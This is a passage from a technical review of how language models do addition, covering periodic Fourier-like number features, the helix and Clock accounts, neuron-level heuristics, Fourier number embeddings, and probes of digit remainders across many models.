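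Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested the carrying explanation directly in GPT-J. They found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If missed carries were the cause, the answers that were 10 too low should mostly come from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but they did not come from such sums significantly more often than other errors did. The final scores explain the errors better. Their strongest wave usually has period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score high, and a general downward slope in the scores favors the lower one.

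Carrying does seem to matter for longer numbers, which models write out over several tokens. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers one digit at a time. Since the model writes the leftmost digit first, it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't yet reached. They propose that it does this with a continuous quantity, the pressure on a column from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the pressure on the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which the model should round down to a carry of 1. When the pressure is close to a whole number, a little internal noise pushes it past that number, and the digit comes out one too high or too low. The vectors in the last layer fit this proposal, since the pressure changes smoothly from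 one digit's region to the next.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found similar mistakes in large commercial models, all of which did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways. In the second, it got a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying when a column added up to 9. A wrong carry always lands to the left of the units column, so it also changes the answer by a multiple of 10. The similarity between GPT-4's and GPT-J's errors therefore doesn't prove that the two models added in the same way.

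### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark also give the account closest to that of Zhou and colleagues. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With only a short instruction, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. GPT-J could not do the task without examples in the 2024 experiments, so it may have learned the expected format from them more than the arithmetic. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in four other open models, consistent formatting of the examples mattered more than whether their answers were correct.

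In this account, a model represents a number $a$ by nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the sine and cosine of $2\pi a/T$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, these would trace a helix, a curve that circles while it rises, and the researchers use the same name for the version with four. They tested it by patching, which means running the model on one sum and inserting a vector from its run on another. If the inserted vector contains the information the model uses, the score for the other sum's answer should rise. At the best layer, that score rose by 8.34 with GPT-J's own vector for the first number and by 7.21 with the fitted helix, but by only 6.13 with a standard nine-dimensional summary of the vector. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

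GPT-J then adds the two numbers using a method called the Clock algorithm, much as the small modular model does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP modules in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores. Exactly how the MLPs combine the two helices is unknown. The authors suspect that they use the same trigonometric identities as the small model, but could not isolate them. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLP modules have a different design.

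Representing numbers along a line and adding lengths would be simpler, but it was much less accurate when Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it with GPT-J's own number vectors, which follow a straight line very closely. For sums below 100, adding along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, against more than 80% for the model itself. As with the period-520 wave, neighboring numbers on the line are too close together.

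The two accounts agree on the periods and on the need for a rough size, but they disagree about attention. Zhou and colleagues assign the modular addition in GPT-2-XL mainly to the attention modules. In GPT-J, the MLPs do the adding. Of its 20 most important attention heads, 11 only move the inputs and 5 pass on a sum that the MLPs have already computed. The models may differ, but the filtering experiment can't rule out that attention mostly moves information in GPT-2-XL too, because removing the fast waves from its output would also stop the remainders of 15 and 93 from reaching the MLPs. The attention module in layer 40 does favor the remainders of 108 rather than those of 15 or 93, but it comes so late in the network that it could be repeating a result from earlier layers. To settle this, researchers would have to find the first module in GPT-2-XL whose output contains the remainders of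 the sum.

### One algorithm or many rules of thumb?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubt that there is a single algorithm. They looked at individual neurons, the units inside an MLP module. Each neuron responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed vector to the module's output. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these follow a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder. Each rule raises the right answer's score a little, and that score ends up highest because many rules apply to the answer at once.

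The group sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the questions the rule applied to, and by less on other questions. But the researchers defined the types themselves, and they counted a neuron as an example if it matched a rule on as little as 60% of the relevant questions. Questions that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer.

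Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view" and note that its main experiments used a fine-tuned model. The objection about fine-tuning is weaker now that the same periods have been found in models without it. The objection that the account is partial is partly about how to describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives the result's rough size, and one that responds to even results gives its remainder when divided by 2, so the sum of many such neurons would look like a combination of slow and fast waves.

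Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, fits either description. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92, while another looks up the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. Suppressing the signal for the final 6 changes the answer to 98, which is about the right size and ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the signal for the final 9 instead gives 91, which is harder to explain. The model also has signals for sums that begin with certain digits, and these don't break down into a few waves.

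The most recent work, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), connects the neurons with the waves. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using waves whose periods include 2, 5 and 10, and later converts 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12, even though months repeat every 12. When the researchers moved the internal result of such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases. They traced the addition to the MLP module in layer 18. Swapping one of the inputs just before this module changed the answer accordingly. This mostly stopped working just after the module, where they could swap the result instead. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that an MLP does the addition in GPT-J.

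Within that module, 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, in groups that each handle one period. A single neuron may seem to follow a rule of thumb while its group computes a wave. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, but they still lead to different predictions. If a model adds with waves, shifting the period-10 wave by a tenth of a turn should change the last digit by one in every sum. If it uses separate rules, the effect should vary from sum to sum, depending on which neurons respond.

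Feucht and colleagues came close to this test by resetting several waves at once to encode a different sum. On average, the answers moved to the new target, even for months and weekdays, although the researchers had located the waves using only addition problems. But they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal. In GPT-J, replacing the activity of the important neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of their performance. Something besides these waves probably also influences the answer in both models.

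## 2024 to 2026: where the number features come from and when a model can use them

In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues traced the waves in GPT-2-XL to pre-training, the model's earlier training on ordinary text. The token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 have spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the same periods as in the modules' outputs. Several other pre-trained models have similar spikes.

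To test the role of pre-training, the researchers trained the same network from random starting weights on only addition questions. It got 94.44% right after 500 passes through the data, while the pre-trained version got 99.74% right after 50. The network trained from scratch had no spikes in its embeddings or module outputs. All its test answers were within 2 of the correct sum, which fits a model that estimates the size of a sum but has no separate signal for the last digit.

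GPT-2-small, with 124 million weights, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. The group then gave it pre-trained token embeddings, froze them and trained everything else from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. The embeddings made the difference, but they also contain other information, such as a number's rough size. Because the researchers replaced them whole, the experiment doesn't show that the periodic part caused the improvement.

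### Building the waves into the input

FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, doesn't rely on pre-training to produce the waves. Zhou and colleagues represent each number as a single token and use two entries of its embedding for each digit:

$$\phi(x,T) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right), \qquad T = 10, 100, 1000, \dots$$

For 18, the period-10 pair is (0.31, −0.95), a point eight tenths of the way around a circle. The period-100 pair is (0.43, 0.90), 18 hundredths of the way around. In principle the second pair is enough to identify any number below 100, but 18 and 19 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle. To read the answer, the software takes two entries of the model's final vector for each digit and picks the nearest of ten evenly spaced points on a circle.

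A network trained from scratch with FoNE reached 99% accuracy at adding six-digit decimals with 6,400 examples. With ordinary tokens, or with one token per digit, it needed 409,600 examples, 64 times as many. Replacing the base period of 10 with 5 reduced accuracy to 1.52%, because the digits 2 and 7 then have the same code. On multiplication with products of up to eight digits, FoNE reached 98.56% accuracy, compared with 81.21% for one token per digit and 8.05% for ordinary tokens.

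Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, object that such a code suits addition much better than multiplication. Addition is just rotation, as in the small modular model, and needs no carrying. In multiplication of whole numbers, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the factors, but the higher digits depend on several digits of both. According to Kreitner and colleagues, a network therefore has to decode the waves into digits, multiply, carry and encode the result again. They trained small language models on text and several numerical tasks at once, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Their own encoding, which uses the 64 bits computers use to store a number, was nearly perfect on all three.

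FoNE shows that periodic features help a network when a designer supplies them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found similar features in ordinary pre-trained models. For each digit of a number, they trained a probe that maps the model's internal vector to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases stayed below about 20% accuracy, and probes for the whole number at once stayed below 1%. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokenization doesn't explain why it represents digits separately.

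This code resembles the waves in the other accounts. The tens digit of 18 is 1, a tenth of a turn on the probe's circle, while a wave of period 100 puts 18 at 18 hundredths of a turn. The two angles always differ by less than a tenth of a turn, so both methods may be detecting the same pattern. Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses this code. They flipped one digit's point to the opposite side of the circle, which should change 375 to 325, and asked the model to add 0. It gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, although about half of the answers were close. They suspect that the model has other representations of the number, or that it had already passed on some of the information before they intervened.

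### Spikes without usable remainders

By 2026 researchers had reported spikes in many models and often treated them as a sign that a model had learned remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues found spikes in a much wider range of systems: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They also counted how often each number occurs in the training text, applied Fourier analysis to the counts, and found the same spikes without using a model. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than their neighbors, so a repeating pattern in the counts isn't surprising.

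The group then trained several models on the same text, about 10 billion tokens of web pages, and used linear probes to test whether the remainders could be read from the embeddings. All the models had spikes. For remainders modulo 10, the probe on the transformer, which had about 300 million weights, reached a kappa of 85.4% (0 is chance and 100% is perfect). Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, reached 77.8% and 80.1%. The word-embedding method word2vec reached 29.3%, and an LSTM stayed near 0. The transformer's score fell to 72.1% when the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, was AdamW instead of Muon.

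A theorem in the paper describes how far spikes and probes can diverge. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power (squared strength) of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers, including those with periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on. Group the numbers by remainder and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ embeddings. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

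The power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are. If it is zero, the averages are all equal. The theorem's claim that no linear probe can then do better than chance is slightly too strong. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, even and odd numbers both average 0, but the rule "positive means odd" is right four times out of six. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, would not find this rule, because its best weights are zero when the averages are equal. So in practice, a probe needs some power at period $T$ to do better than chance.

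But power is not sufficient, however large it is. The proof uses embeddings that consist of a single number,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ is the number of whole times that $T$ fits into $n$. Take $T = 10$, $A = 1$ and the numbers 0 to 999. Since 108 contains ten whole tens and leaves 8, its embedding is $8 + 10B$. If $B$ is 0.001, this equals 8.01, and every number that ends in 8 lies between 8 and 8.1. The ten groups are well separated, and a probe can get every number right.

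If $B$ is 10, then $e(n) = n$, so the embedding of 108 is 108. A linear probe with ten possible answers can only cut this number line into ten stretches, one per answer, and each run of ten consecutive numbers contains every last digit once. The probe can therefore get at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, or 10.9%. The power at period 10 is the same as before, because the $B$ term has the same average in every group.

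High power doesn't always produce a visible spike, though. On the number line, waves with periods just above and below 10 are about as strong as the wave of period 10, so a chart would show no peak there. An intermediate value, $B = 5$, gives a clearer counterexample, because the wave of period 10 is about twice as strong as its neighbors and a linear probe still gets no more than 11% right.

The construction works because both terms lie along the same line. If they pointed in different directions, a probe could measure along one and ignore the other. (The web summary by Fu and colleagues puts the terms on independent axes, where a probe would in fact succeed.) A probe's success on a real model therefore depends on whether differences between numbers with the same remainder hide the differences between the groups.

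This appears to be what happens in the LSTM. It has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the separation between its groups, relative to the spread within them, is about a hundred times smaller. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changed nothing. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add its output to its input as a transformer's layers do, raised kappa to 39% modulo 10 and 85% modulo 2. The condition number of the spread within groups fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Much of the problem here was the missing residual connections, whereas in the 2023 regression study the group suspected the LSTM's limited memory.

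### What the training text contributes

To find out which information in the text makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under altered conditions. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each document with a sequence of numbers from other documents, so the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words. In another, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. They also limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could relate to one another.

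| Training condition | Kappa for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | about 0 |

The spikes stayed nearly the same throughout, so frequency alone is enough to produce them. Readable remainders depend on the words and other numbers that appear near a number. No single source of information accounts for the whole score. Even when numbers could not interact with each other, the transformer scored 45.0% using the surrounding words, well above word2vec.

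The original model also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the model trained on randomly drawn numbers, which fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic. But drawing numbers at random also removes everything else that text can teach about individual numbers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the remainders.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how patterns of co-occurrence can produce waves. Suppose the frequency with which two months appear together depends only on the time between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are Fourier waves, and simple word-embedding methods learn the strongest ones. The slowest wave, with a period of twelve months,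 arranges the months in a circle. This circle remains even if the researchers remove all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still carry information about the season.

The transformer that learned remainders from the surrounding words alone may have benefited from a similar effect, but Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and places, not the remainders of numbers. In the cases they solve exactly, words appear together less often the further apart they are, and faster waves are always weaker than slower ones, which would not produce a peak at period 10. Extending the theory to last digits would require showing that numbers with the same last digit tend to appear in similar contexts.

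### Learning remainders from addition

Models can also acquire readable remainders from arithmetic alone, depending on how the tokenizer divides the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Take 123,456 + 700,789 = 824,245. The last tokens of the two inputs are 456 and 789, which add up to 1,245, so the model has to output 245 and carry 1. In general, each output token is

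$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. The task therefore forces the model to work with remainders modulo 1,000, and these also determine the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The models used the same embeddings for input and output, so training on the answers shaped the embeddings directly. The probes were nearly perfect for all three remainders with both optimizers.

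Three-digit addition with sums up to 999 gave much less consistent results. Every number and every sum was a single token, so no sum wrapped around. With Muon, the models developed peaks at unrelated periods, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to add numbers it had not seen, but another run with different random starting weights never did. The group also trained models on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. Remainders were readable with the tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit tokens, but not with the one that kept most numbers whole.

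The base of the number system determines which remainders appear. After training on base-15 addition, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced neither the expected spikes nor readable remainders. The group suggests this is because a model can split addition modulo 10 into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but can't split addition modulo 16 this way because 2 is the only prime factor of 16. This is still a conjecture, since the last digit in base 16 also shows whether a number is even.

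### What remains of the 2024 account

These results change the interpretation of the group's 2024 experiment with models trained from scratch. Every number in that experiment was a single token, and training on addition doesn't reliably produce readable remainders in that case. The experiment showed that pre-training helped on that task, but models can also acquire readable remainders in other ways.

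Fu and colleagues list their own 2024 paper among the studies that documented spikes, and add that spikes alone do not show that a probe can separate the remainders. This weakens the 2024 results that rest only on spectra, such as those for other models' embeddings and for multiplication. The filtering tests are stronger evidence because they changed the model's answers in the predicted ways. For instance, the period-2 wave followed the parity of each sum, which it could not have done if it only reflected how common each number is.

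Later probes also confirmed that pre-trained embeddings contain more than spikes. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. For remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, kappa was at least 98.4% in every model, including GPT-2-XL. The embeddings that raised GPT-2-small to 100% in 2024 therefore contained readable remainders. For remainders modulo 7, kappa stayed near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it reached 84.4%. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that different model families develop equivalent wave structures and broadly interchangeable number representations, which also suggests that the models share more than a spectrum.

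Even when probes can read the remainders of two inputs from a model, the model may not compute the remainder of their sum. *Convergent Evolution* reports a kappa of 99.8% modulo 10 for the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), probes on a version of that model fine-tuned on addition read the last digits of the two inputs with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7%, where chance is 10%. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, however, Feucht and colleagues found the waves of the sum with linear probes. These waves appear from about layer 15, where the two inputs reach the last position, with clear signals at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.
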